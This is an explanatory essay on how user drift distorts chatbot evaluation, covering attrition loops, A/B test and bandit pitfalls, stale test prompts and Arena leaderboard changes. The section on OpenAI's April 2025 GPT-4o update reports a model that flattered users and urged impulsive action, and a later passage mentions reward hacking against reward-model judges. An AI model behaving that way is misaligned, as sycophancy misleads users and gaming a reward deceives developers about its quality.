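Day users come back the next day, but people who give up on a product may not. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the result as a loop. A model trained for the lowest average error tends to serve small groups badly. Some of their members leave, the next model has less data from them and serves them worse still, and more of them leave. The number of users in group g follows the rule

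$$\lambda_g(t+1)=\lambda_g(t)\,\nu(R_g(t))+b_g$$

Here λ is the number of users, R is the group's average error under the current model, and b is the number of newcomers per round. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the error rises.

An example of the loop starts with 1,000 work users and 1,000 leisure users, and 100 of each join every month. A user's monthly chance of leaving is R/4, where R is the share of responses in the style that user likes less, so someone who always got that style would have a 25% chance of leaving. Everyone rates equally often, tastes stay the same as in the noon example, and the developer retrains monthly with β at 0.1.

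| Time | Work users | Leisure users | B's win rate | Policy writes B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.0% | 88% |
| After 6 months | 807 | 1,082 | 57.2% | 95% |
| After 12 months | 726 | 1,153 | 58.4% | 97% |
| Long run | 671 | 1,301 | 59.8% | 98% |

A third of the work users leave, and those who remain get the style they prefer slightly less often, 40% of the time instead of 42%. The overall results would still look good to the developer, because B's win rate rises by almost five points and the share of responses in the style users prefer rises from 54% to 59%. The total number of users falls by about 6% in the first year and then mostly recovers.

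Retraining causes only part of this drift. If the developer had trained only once, at the start, B's win rate would still have reached 58.7%, because the first model already drove work users away.

In other cases, retraining matters more. Hashimoto and colleagues give an example in which one group wants a setting of −1, another wants +1, and the model is set to the average across users. When the groups are the same size, the setting is 0 and both are equally dissatisfied. Under one plausible rule for who stays, this balance is unstable. If one group's share reaches 51% by chance, the average moves towards that group's preference, its members become a little more likely to stay, and its share rises to about 51.1% in the next round. Without intervention, the lead keeps growing until the model serves only that group.

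The researchers also tested an autocomplete system with 1,000 crowd workers. Each worker retyped ten tweets written in either African American English or standard American English, with autocomplete from a model trained on some mixture of the two. The workers then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate what would happen over many rounds.

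Their remedy trains the model to do well on the worst plausible mix of users near the observed one. In practice, training ignores examples the model already handles well and gives extra weight to those it handles badly. The method requires no group labels, only an estimate of how small the smallest group might be. In the simulation, it raised the African American English group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while the other group did slightly worse.

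Nobody in this study left a product, and saying "no" to a survey question is easier than giving up a tool one relies on. The workers also didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing. The remedy has a weakness when applied to user feedback. It gives extra weight to every example the model handles badly, whether it comes from a neglected group, a mistaken tap, or someone trying to mislead the model.

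*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that a fairness rule can make the smaller group shrink faster if it equalises something other than what makes people stay. For example, a chatbot company might make its answers equally accurate for two groups and still lose one of them because those users dislike the tone.

### Recent theory and missing measurements

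Recent work on this loop is mostly mathematical. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) treats accuracy as a scarce resource that groups of users compete for, as species compete for food. Groups that get accurate predictions grow, for example because satisfied users invite their friends, and the others shrink.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a company can learn about potential users from existing ones when both react to the model. In the worst case, the existing users' behaviour confirms the model's predictions while the wider population's contradicts them. The invented example partly resembles this case, because the people who stay increasingly prefer warm responses and so seem to confirm the developer's choice. Rodemann and colleagues also found that the more a model changes people's behaviour, the harder it becomes to learn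 from them.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that repeated retraining can stabilize even when a model strongly affects its own data, as long as the data contain a small signal that the model doesn't influence and the training is suitably constrained. For a chatbot, regular ratings from a fixed panel of people might provide such a signal. But a stable outcome can still leave some users out. In the example, the work and leisure users reach a stable balance with a third of the work users missing.

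No public study appears to have followed a chatbot's users through several retrainings to see who left and how the feedback changed. The higher success rate among long-standing Claude users fits this loop but doesn't establish it. A company could look for the loop in its own records by grouping users by their early ratings of a new version and checking whether those who disliked it were more likely to stop using the model. This would miss anyone who left without ever rating a response.

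## How drift misleads A/B tests and adaptive experiments

A company can test whether a new model version is better by comparing ratings from before and after the switch, or by running both versions at once. Drift can make the before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose work users approve of 70% of the old version's responses and personal users approve of 80%, and approval of the new version is one percentage point lower in both groups. Suppose also that, as with Claude, personal users make up about 35% of the total on weekdays and 50% at weekends. If the company switches to the new version on a Saturday, overall approval rises from 73.5% on Friday to 74%, because the larger share of personal users more than offsets the drop within each group.

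An A/B test would have revealed this, because the old version would have scored 75% on the same Saturday. In slides about its experiments, Microsoft (2009) explains that when two versions run at the same time, only the change or chance can explain a difference in their results.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair among the people who are present, but it doesn't make those people resemble next month's users. If everyone rates equally often, a test run at time t measures

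$$\Delta(t)=\sum_g s_g(t)\,\tau_g$$

where s is each group's share of users and τ is the new version's effect on that group. Both arms of the test (the two versions, each with its assigned users) have the same shares, apart from chance. When the effect is one point in every group, the shares don't matter. When groups react differently, the answer depends on who was there.

### Part of a week, or one week of the year

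Suppose a new version lowers approval by four points among work users and raises it by six among personal users. With the same weekday and weekend shares as before, and equal numbers of ratings each day, the result depends on when the test runs:

| Days in the test | Measured effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Monday to Friday | −0.5 points |
| Friday to Sunday | +0.5 points |
| Monday to Sunday | −0.1 points |

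Each of these tests compares the two versions fairly, but they measure the effect on different mixes of people, so a larger sample wouldn't make the three results agree. The usual remedy is to run tests for whole weeks, which is awkward for a company that releases quickly. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so it could release more than 30 before a one-week test ended.

Meta's tests of its AI characters do last a full week. Nie and colleagues report these results for the eight versions released after the public launch. Breadth is again the average share of days on which a user was active, and depth is the average engagement among users who engaged at all.

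| Version | Release date | Change in breadth (95% interval) | Change in depth (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 August 2024 | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | 11 September | +1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | 30 September | +2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | 25 October | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | 25 November | +0.1% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) |
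| 13 | 5 January 2025 | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) |
| 14 | 14 February | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 | 25 March | +0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) |

According to the paper's introduction, seven of the eight versions improved both measures. The count is six in the detailed results, because version 8's breadth fell slightly, by an amount chance could explain.

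Running a test for a full week balances weekdays and weekends, but not seasons or special occasions. Nie and colleagues don't give the dates of their tests. Version 14, which had the largest rise in breadth, came out on Valentine's Day, and some people use these characters for romantic role-play. If the test ran around then, the rise was still real for the people in it, because the old version had the same Valentine's audience, but it might have been smaller at another time of year.

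If each test compared a version with the one before, multiplying the eight changes in breadth gives a total gain of about 21%. This assumes that every gain lasted and would have been the same size in other weeks. The intervals in the table account for chance in which users were assigned to each arm, but not for later changes in the audience.

### Novelty, habit and slow effects

Users may also react differently to a change in its first week than in its tenth. People try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, which is called a novelty effect. Habit can have the opposite effect. Microsoft gives the example of new website navigation, which may perform worse for a while even if it is the better design.

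*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that chatbot users learn to avoid tasks that earlier models did badly. If a new model can do those tasks, a short test may miss the improvement because users don't ask for them. The paper suggests that a change in what people ask for could be useful feedback. For example, requests for spreadsheet formulas might rise slowly in the new version's arm before any rating changes.

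Experimenters often deal with novelty by discarding the first few days of a test, called the burn-in period. Suppose a new version raises approval by six points on the first day, and every two days the gain falls halfway towards its lasting value of one point. The average gain over a seven-day test is 3.2 points. Discarding the first three days lowers the average to 2.1, which is closer to the lasting effect, but leaves only four-sevenths of the data. If the test began on a Monday, the remaining days run from Thursday to Sunday, so half of them are at the weekend. A company that wants a full week of data after a three-day burn-in needs a ten-day test.

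Practitioners disagree about how much this matters. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) reports the views of people who run experiments at technology companies. Most agreed that effects commonly change in size after the first few days, but usually not in direction. One platform ignores data from those days, while some participants thought novelty effects wouldn't normally change a decision.

Some effects take much longer to appear. According to the same report, when a social media company changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its long-term size. If the effect starts at zero and closes the same fraction of the remaining gap each day, it reaches about 15% of its long-term size by the end of a one-week test. An effect can also change sign. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first, but after a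 year it was higher than in the control group.

These examples come from social media, and a chatbot's users may adjust faster or slower. Still, Meta's breadth measure is close to a count of daily active users, so a week may be too short for a lasting change to appear in full or for a temporary one to fade. For example, Meta's gain from adding image generation may have shrunk later, as ChatGPT's burst of image requests did.

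*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this kind of learning directly, in a study of how readily people click on search ads. One method shows two groups different ads for a long period, then shows both the same ads. Any difference that remains must come from what people learned earlier. Another method compares people who have seen the new ads for weeks with people seeing them for the first time that day.

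Their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* found that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove these changes. People learned to ignore ads after seeing bad ones, so showing more bad ads could raise revenue in a short test but lower it later. Google used such studies in deciding to halve its search ad load on mobile phones.

A chatbot company could do the same with a warmer version. It would give one group the warm model and another the current model for two months, then give everyone the current model. If the first group then used the product less than the second, the warmth had probably reduced their trust somewhat, regardless of how they had rated the warm model. Early approval doesn't reliably predict this effect, as OpenAI learned in 2025 when it withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT that had done well in tests with users.

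Han and colleagues found that new users of Meta's assistant who left hearts were more likely to be active in the second week, even after the researchers controlled for how much they used it on the first day. This is some evidence that hearts reflect more than a passing reaction. But people who already like the assistant would both leave hearts and come back, so the correlation doesn't show that training a model to earn more hearts would keep more users.

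### Heavy users in short tests

A short test also over-represents heavy users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half visit every day, and the other half each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users make up about two-thirds of the test but only half of the user base.

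Suppose half of a model's users are heavy users and half are light users, and a new version raises approval by two points among heavy users but lowers it by three among light users. Average approval across all users falls by half a point. A one-day test shows a gain of a third of a point, because two thirds of the users who visit that day are heavy users. After a week, nearly all the light users have visited, and the test correctly shows a loss.

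Real products have many people who visit much less often. Someone who is active on a share p of days will appear in a k-day test with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A person who visits about once a month has a 21% chance of appearing in a one-week test and a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test. Wang and colleagues proved that when a product has many such people, the bias in a common measure of the average effect shrinks only in inverse proportion to the length of the test, so doubling the length halves the bias. If users' activity is spread evenly from almost never to every day, a one-week test overstates the average effect by a seventh, because it leaves out people who never turned up and so felt no effect.

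This pattern makes a correction possible. Suppose the true effect is a and the estimate after k days is a + b/k, where b is unknown. The estimate from k − 1 days has the same a and b, so the two can be combined to cancel the bias:

$$\hat a=k\,h(k)-(k-1)\,h(k-1)$$

Here h(k) is the estimate from k days. If seven days give an effect of 4.8 and six days give 4.9, the corrected effect is 7 × 4.8 − 6 × 4.9 = 4.2. To reduce noise, the researchers leave out each day in turn and average the results.

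In simulated two-week tests with a true effect of 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, and the correction removed nearly all of that error. In simulations with an added novelty effect, the correction reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013. The correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. Meta's breadth measure is meant to detect that change, so the correction wouldn't suit a release like version 14.

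A longer test doesn't reduce heavy users' weight if the company measures approval per message or per visit. In the 200-user example, heavy users make two-thirds of the visits every day, and they will still do so after a year. That weight is appropriate if the company wants to improve the average conversation, but a company that wants to help the average person should average approval within each user before averaging across users.

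### Results that leave people out

Even a randomised comparison stops being fair if the analysis includes only some people and the new version affects who they are.

This problem can affect Meta's depth measure. Suppose each arm has 1,000 users. With the old version, 500 of them use the characters during the week and send 20 messages each. With the new version, the same 500 send 21 each, and another 100 people try the characters and send five each. Nobody sends fewer messages, but average depth falls from 20 to 18.3. Version 12's fall in depth probably has a different cause, since its breadth hardly changed.

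Approval rates have the same weakness, because a version's approval rate may rise if its critics stop rating. Counting hearts per message partly avoids this problem, but if critics stop using the version altogether, their messages also drop out of the count and the rate may still rise.

People who leave altogether cause the largest errors in long tests. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) warns that when a version changes who stays, an average over the users who are still active can miss its total effect. It proposes jointly estimating the long-term effect on active users and the change in how much value users will bring before they leave. A simpler safeguard is to report an outcome for everyone originally assigned, such as the number of days active, counting those who left as zero.

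### A million prompts are not a million people

In Meta's test of assistants trained to earn hearts, the version with the lower weight on hearts received them at a 9.7% higher rate than the ordinary model. With the million prompts per arm that Han and colleagues used in their calculation, that is about 1,000 hearts for the ordinary model and 1,097 for the other version.

To see whether chance could explain the rise, they computed its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, as

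$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{N}+\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{N}}$$

where p is the rate of hearts in the new (t) and ordinary (c) arms and N is a million. The observed difference is 2.12 times the standard error, which gives p = 0.034. In other words, if the two models were equally likely to earn hearts, a difference this large would occur by chance in about 3.4% of tests.

The formula treats every prompt as an independent trial. But the company assigned whole users to each arm, and a user who leaves one heart may well leave another. If a few enthusiasts land in the same arm, all their hearts count toward that arm. This is a case of a more general mistake, assuming that the usual formulas for standard deviations apply, which Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) encountered at Microsoft and list in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web*.

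Statisticians measure the problem with the design effect, the true variance divided by the variance the simple formula gives. To correct the ratio of 2.12, we divide it by the square root of the design effect. A design effect of only 1.17 lowers the ratio to 1.96, the usual threshold for significance.

For a rare reaction such as a heart, the design effect is roughly the average of the squared number of hearts per user, divided by the average number per user, counting only users who leave at least one heart. The table applies this to Meta's two results.

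| Users who left any hearts | Design effect | p-value for the 9.7% rise | p-value for the 28% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All left one | 1.00 | 0.034 | below 0.001 |
| One in ten left two, the rest one | 1.18 | 0.051 | below 0.001 |
| Half left two, half left one | 1.67 | 0.10 | below 0.001 |
| Half left three, half left one | 2.50 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |

The 9.7% rise is no longer statistically significant if even one in ten of the users who left a heart left a second one, which seems very likely because hearts cluster in affectionate conversations. The 28% rise is much safer, because it would stay significant unless the design effect reached about 9. The 9.7% rise may still be real, since more training for hearts should produce more hearts and the 28% rise suggests that it did, but it is weak evidence on its own.

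The remedy is to calculate one result per user and then compare users. Nie and colleagues do this for Meta's characters, so their intervals account for the similarity in a person's behaviour from one day to the next.

A company can check its formulas with an A/A test, in which both arms get the same version. If the formulas are right, about 5% of these tests should show a significant difference. With a design effect of 2, using the simple formula would raise that to about 17%.

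### When the split changes during a test

The discussion so far has assumed that each version's share of traffic stays the same throughout a test. But companies often give the new version a smaller share at first, in case it has a serious fault. Microsoft describes starting at 0.1% of users and working up to 50%. A small group is enough to reveal a serious fault, since detecting a 10% difference takes only 1/10,000 as many users as detecting a 0.1% difference.

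Changing the share of users who get each version during an experiment can reverse its result. Microsoft's slides give a simplified example, based on work by Crook and colleagues, of a website with a million users a day. The new version gets 1% of users on Friday and half on Saturday. Results are given as the percentage of users who convert, for example by buying something.

| | Friday | Saturday | Both days |
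|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| New version | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version has a higher conversion rate than the old one on each day, but a lower rate when the two days are combined. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. People convert about half as often on Saturday as on Friday, and 98% of the new version's users come from Saturday, compared with 34% of the old version's. Pooling the days therefore mostly compares Saturday users of the new version with Friday users of the old one, which is the kind of before-and-after comparison the A/B test was meant to avoid.

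To correct this, the analyst compares the versions within each day and then combines the days in the same proportions for both:

$$\hat\Delta=\sum_d \frac{N_d}{N}\left(\bar y_{\text{new},d}-\bar y_{\text{old},d}\right)$$

Here N_d is the total number of users on day d, and ȳ is a version's average result that day. Both days had a million users, so the new version's rate is 1.75% and the old version's is 1.51%. Yelp's *Analyzing Experiments with Changing Cohort Allocations* (2021) describes the same pitfall in tests that grow from a small share of users to half of them.

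Discarding the early days of a test and keeping only those with an even split can fail when each user keeps the version assigned on their first visit, as *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2020) shows. Frequent users tend to arrive early, so the people assigned in the last phase are mostly infrequent users, even if that phase lasts a full week.

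The post simulates two million visitors to a fantasy football site. The new design suits frequent users and the old one suits infrequent users. The new design goes to 10% of arriving users in the first half of the week and 50% in the second. Frequent users are half of all visitors, but they make up 57% of the old design's users and 33% of the new one's. The pooled result favours the new design, although the old one is better for users overall. The experimenter keeps the old design if the share stays at 10% throughout or if the analysis uses the weighted formula.

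### When an algorithm moves the traffic

Some experiments continuously change the split between versions. A multi-armed bandit algorithm sends more users to whichever version seems to be doing better, so that fewer people get the worse one during the test. Thompson sampling, a popular method, keeps a probability distribution for each version's average result and gives each new user a version with a probability equal to the current chance that this version is the best.

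The standard form assumes that Monday's users are interchangeable with Saturday's. Suppose a chatbot company compares terse version A with warm version B over a week, with 100,000 ratings a day:

| | Weekdays | Weekend | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of A | 70% | 76% | 71.7% |
| Approval of B | 68% | 84% | 72.6% |

B is better over the week, but after an even split of users on Monday, the algorithm puts the probability that A is better close to 100%. If it sends 95% of users to A from Tuesday on, A ends the week with an average of 71.8% and B with 70.0%. A comes out ahead because most of B's ratings date from Monday, while A's average includes a normal share of the higher weekend ratings.

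The company can recover the right answer from these data by averaging within each day first, because B still got 5% of weekend users. If the algorithm had sent B no users at the weekend, the company could not have calculated how B would have done then.

In the fantasy football simulation, Thompson sampling usually picked the wrong design. It also produced fewer sign-ups during the test than a plain A/B test in 267 of 300 runs, although getting more sign-ups during the test is the reason to use a bandit. Its estimates often became overconfident based on data from the early, frequent users, and it sent nearly everyone to the design those users preferred. The size of the failure depends on the simulation's invented preferences, but the cause is realistic. Optimizely, which sells software for running such tests, warns that shifting traffic while conversion rates vary by season can substantially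 bias the estimated difference between designs.

### Deconfounded Thompson sampling

Qin and Russo (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, propose a way to keep the benefit of moving traffic without confusing the day with the version. Their model applies to a company that will eventually choose one version for everyone. Each user arrives in a context x, which could be a day of the week, a country or a time. Version i has an average result in each context, and its overall value is

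$$r(i)=\sum_x w_x\,\theta^{(i)}_x$$

where θ is the version's unknown average result in context x and w is that context's share of the population the company cares about. The company must supply the weights. Qin and Russo suggest taking them from past records, such as the mix of visitors over the previous month, since nobody needs an experiment to count users. For a week-long test, each day could have a weight of one-seventh.

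The algorithm, called deconfounded Thompson sampling, then works as follows:

1. It starts with a probability distribution over every version's result in every context. This includes an assumption about how similar the contexts are.
2. When a user arrives, it draws one complete set of possible results from that distribution, including results for days that haven't happened yet.
3. It averages each version's drawn results with the population weights and gives the user the version with the highest average. Today's context plays no part in this choice.
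4. When the user's reaction comes in, the algorithm updates its estimate for that version in the context where the user saw it.
5. At the end, the company releases the version with the highest expected overall value.

In the chatbot example, suppose that before the test the difference between A and B on any one day could plausibly go either way, with a standard deviation of five points, and that one day reveals nothing about another. Suppose too that each day brings enough ratings to measure both versions precisely. The chance that A is better over the whole week then changes like this:

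| End of | A's lead that day | Chance that A is better over the week |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 points | 56% |
| Wednesday | 2 points | 73% |
| Friday | 2 points | 92% |
| Saturday | −8 points | 66% |
| Sunday | −8 points | 0% |

These chances are also A's share of traffic the next morning. After Monday, the ordinary algorithm sends almost everyone to A, but this one counts Monday as only one-seventh of the weekly result. On Saturday it still sends about 8% of early users to B, which is enough to show that B does much better at the weekend. If the company had assumed that the days were very similar, the algorithm would have committed to A sooner, so the company has to choose this assumption carefully.

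Accounting for context isn't enough. Another bandit method, upper confidence bound, always picks the version with the highest optimistic estimate. Qin and Russo analyse a two-day test in which this method can choose the same version all through the first day. More first-day data can't reduce the uncertainty about how that version will do on the second day, so its optimistic estimate stays high. The test then collects no first-day data on the other version, and the method may release the wrong one.

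Thompson sampling avoids this because it chooses at random. If the starting assumptions are right, the average value of 1 divided by the best version's share of traffic equals the number of versions. With two versions that average is 2, the same as in an even split. The best version can still get little traffic at times, but rarely for long. Qin and Russo use this fact to prove that the expected loss from releasing the wrong version is at most about

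$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log k}{\text{precision}}}$$

up to a factor that is roughly constant when single reactions are noisy. Here k is the number of versions. Precision measures how well the company would know a version's overall value if it had given that version to every user so far. It rises in jumps as new days begin, because a million ratings from Monday leave Sunday unknown.

The researchers simulated a week with 100 users a day. An even split, a method that drops clearly inferior versions, and the researchers' own algorithm all found a nearly optimal version by the end, but their algorithm gave fewer users a poor version than the other two. Ordinary Thompson sampling and the upper confidence bound method failed to gather the necessary information. Every method worked when the days were shuffled, so the failures came from the order of the days rather than the differences between them.

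No published study has tested the method on chatbot feedback, and some of its assumptions may not hold there. It assumes that the versions don't affect which users arrive next, so it doesn't correct for one version driving people away. When nobody knows the cause of a drift, the method can use time as a context, but it then needs an assumption about how quickly results can change. It also can't learn about people who never appear during the test. If students make up a fifth of the chosen population but are away because the test runs in July, the algorithm has to estimate their reactions from its starting assumptions.

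Unofficial Google Data Science recommends that a company choosing one of two versions to release consider whether a bandit is worth the trouble. Splitting traffic evenly over whole weeks yields less approval during the test than a bandit would, but the result doesn't depend on a model of how the days differ.

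## How evaluations go stale, and how to tell a changed audience from a changed model

An A/B test compares two versions of a model on the same audience, but it usually ends within weeks. To follow a model for longer, developers rely on fixed sets of test prompts and on live measures such as the approval rate. As people's use of the product changes, scores on the fixed prompts become a poorer guide to how well the model serves current users. Live measures reflect current users, but they can rise or fall because the audience has changed, even if the model hasn't.

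### OpenAI's sycophancy release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

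Changing the weights of the feedback signals can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one, even if the users stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores the candid answer one point higher, and the thumbs-based signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs-based signal has a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. If it has two-fifths, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

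The updated model generally did well on OpenAI's stored test prompts, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

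OpenAI blamed the combined reward signals, not a change in its user population. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. That seems to refer to changes in how people use the product rather than in who uses it. In its longer account, OpenAI added that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much of even a year earlier. It presented this as a lesson from the episode, not the cause.

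Growth in requests for personal advice would still make an old test set misleading. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 20% of conversations about personal problems and 1% of all others. If personal problems make up 2% of the test prompts, the measured failure rate is 1.4%. If they grow to 10% of real conversations, the actual rate is 2.9%. Updating the mix of prompts wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI, though, which also needed a test that measured flattery.

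OpenAI has since added one. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and planned an opt-in early testing phase. Those volunteers may find faults that ratings miss, but they are likely to be enthusiasts, so their approval wouldn't show how everyone else will react.

### How quickly test prompts fall behind

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how fast requests change. They sorted the opening messages of English WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 periods by date. They then compared the periods using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike and close to 0 when they are very different. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other, while samples from different periods averaged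 0.54, and scores fell as the time between periods grew. Among the small number of prompts the researchers read themselves, later ones tended to be longer and to give more explicit formatting instructions.

They then trained small language models on older prompts and compared them with models whose training data ran up to the test period. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models with older data had a modest disadvantage: they lost 44% of the comparisons, won 37%, and tied most of the rest. The study's overall loss rate of 73% is higher because it includes comparisons between groups of users and between places, where models trained on another group's prompts lost about 88% of the time. Some of that larger gap may arise because heavy users often reused templates, so a model trained on their prompts may have seen near-copies of the test prompts.

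Nie and colleagues at Meta found that fresh prompts also matter in a live product. They trained the same starting model twice, once on prompts from conversations with the latest version and once on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth. The experiment concerned training, but old prompts would probably be a poor test of the new model too. The experiment can't separate changes in users from changes in the model, because each prompt included earlier turns of the conversation, half of them written by an older model.

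OpenAI now keeps its tests current with a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes recent conversations, removes the old model's response and has the candidate model write a new one. Researchers then look for failures in the new responses and estimate how often each kind will occur after release. Once the model is released, they can check these estimates against real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the method did much better than the alternatives for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models.

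The recycled conversations still come from people who were using the old version, so they can't show who will start using the model after the release or how users will reply to the new responses. Most outside researchers can't use the method because, as OpenAI notes, companies usually can't share private conversations with them.

### A leaderboard whose voters change

The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous responses. It fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes and rescales the scores so that a model with a 400-point lead over another has odds of about 10 to 1 of winning a vote between them.

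*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese made up 5–7% of prompts in 2023, reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. The new leaderboard may have attracted Chinese speakers who later lost interest.

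Many prompts also recurred from one month to the next. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Across the whole sample of about 197,000 conversations over six months, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by a fifth on average. A developer with last month's prompts has therefore already seen some of next month's test prompts, even though the mix changes over the years.

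To estimate how much such a preview could help, the researchers trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. On a set of Arena prompts, the version trained with no Arena data beat a rival 23.5% of the time, and the version trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this test used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but it doesn't affect the count of repeated prompts, which the reply doesn't dispute. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

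A changing audience causes particular trouble when Arena retires a model. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. They also simulated votes on four models while gradually changing the kind of task that voters set. Retiring one model halfway through gave a different final ranking from keeping all four. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that retiring a model can change the ranking, but not how much Arena's ranking has changed.

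In the noon-and-evening example, suppose a terse model and a warm model are compared only while most voters are work users. The warm model wins 46% of the votes, so the terse model leads by 28 points when the site retires it. Later, most voters are leisure users, who would give the warm model 61% of the votes and a 78-point lead. The leaderboard may still put the terse model ahead because no new votes compare the two.

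Arena has changed a good deal since the study. It now keeps a public list of retired models, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the following changes, among others:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Arena limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also gives more weight to battles between models that have met less often. |
| September 2025 | It removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, and marks some scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. |
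| May 2026 | It starts to count votes from battles that interrupt ordinary chats with a single model. |

Arena applies the preliminary label to models it tested anonymously before their public release. This warns readers that the score may shift as voters and prompts change, which is a sensible response to drift.

The battles added in May 2026 changed both the audience and the prompts. The new prompts come mid-conversation and are more often long, difficult or about code. Arena also found two new biases, one towards the response on the left and another towards models from the same company as the model the user had been chatting with. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit so that they no longer affect the models' scores.

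Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often the site chooses each model. The weights correct for unequal numbers of battles but can't correct for a changed audience, because giving a retired model's old votes more weight doesn't show what today's voters would think of it.

A single popular model can also attract new users to an evaluation site. According to LMArena's *Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image)*, an image model that Google tested on the site in 2025 drew more than five million votes. Some of the new visitors asked for pictures in a part of the site where models could only reply in text, and the operators had to filter out those prompts.

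Outsiders can track changes in Arena's prompts but not in its voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data give each vote's time, language and task but don't identify the voter, and that one person may have voted many times. The rise in Russian prompts could therefore come from thousands of newcomers or from fewer, very active regulars.

### When a reward model is the judge

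Since July 2026, Arena has also ranked models with reward models trained on millions of past votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. A reward model's standards stay the same until someone retrains it, so its scores can go out of date just as a fixed set of prompts can. Developers who train a policy against it also risk reward hacking.

Before Meta releases a new version of its AI characters, Nie and colleagues have a reward model compare the new version's responses with the old version's on the same prompts. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal traffic, which came from Meta's researchers, content specialists and outside contractors. In the live A/B test, its engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

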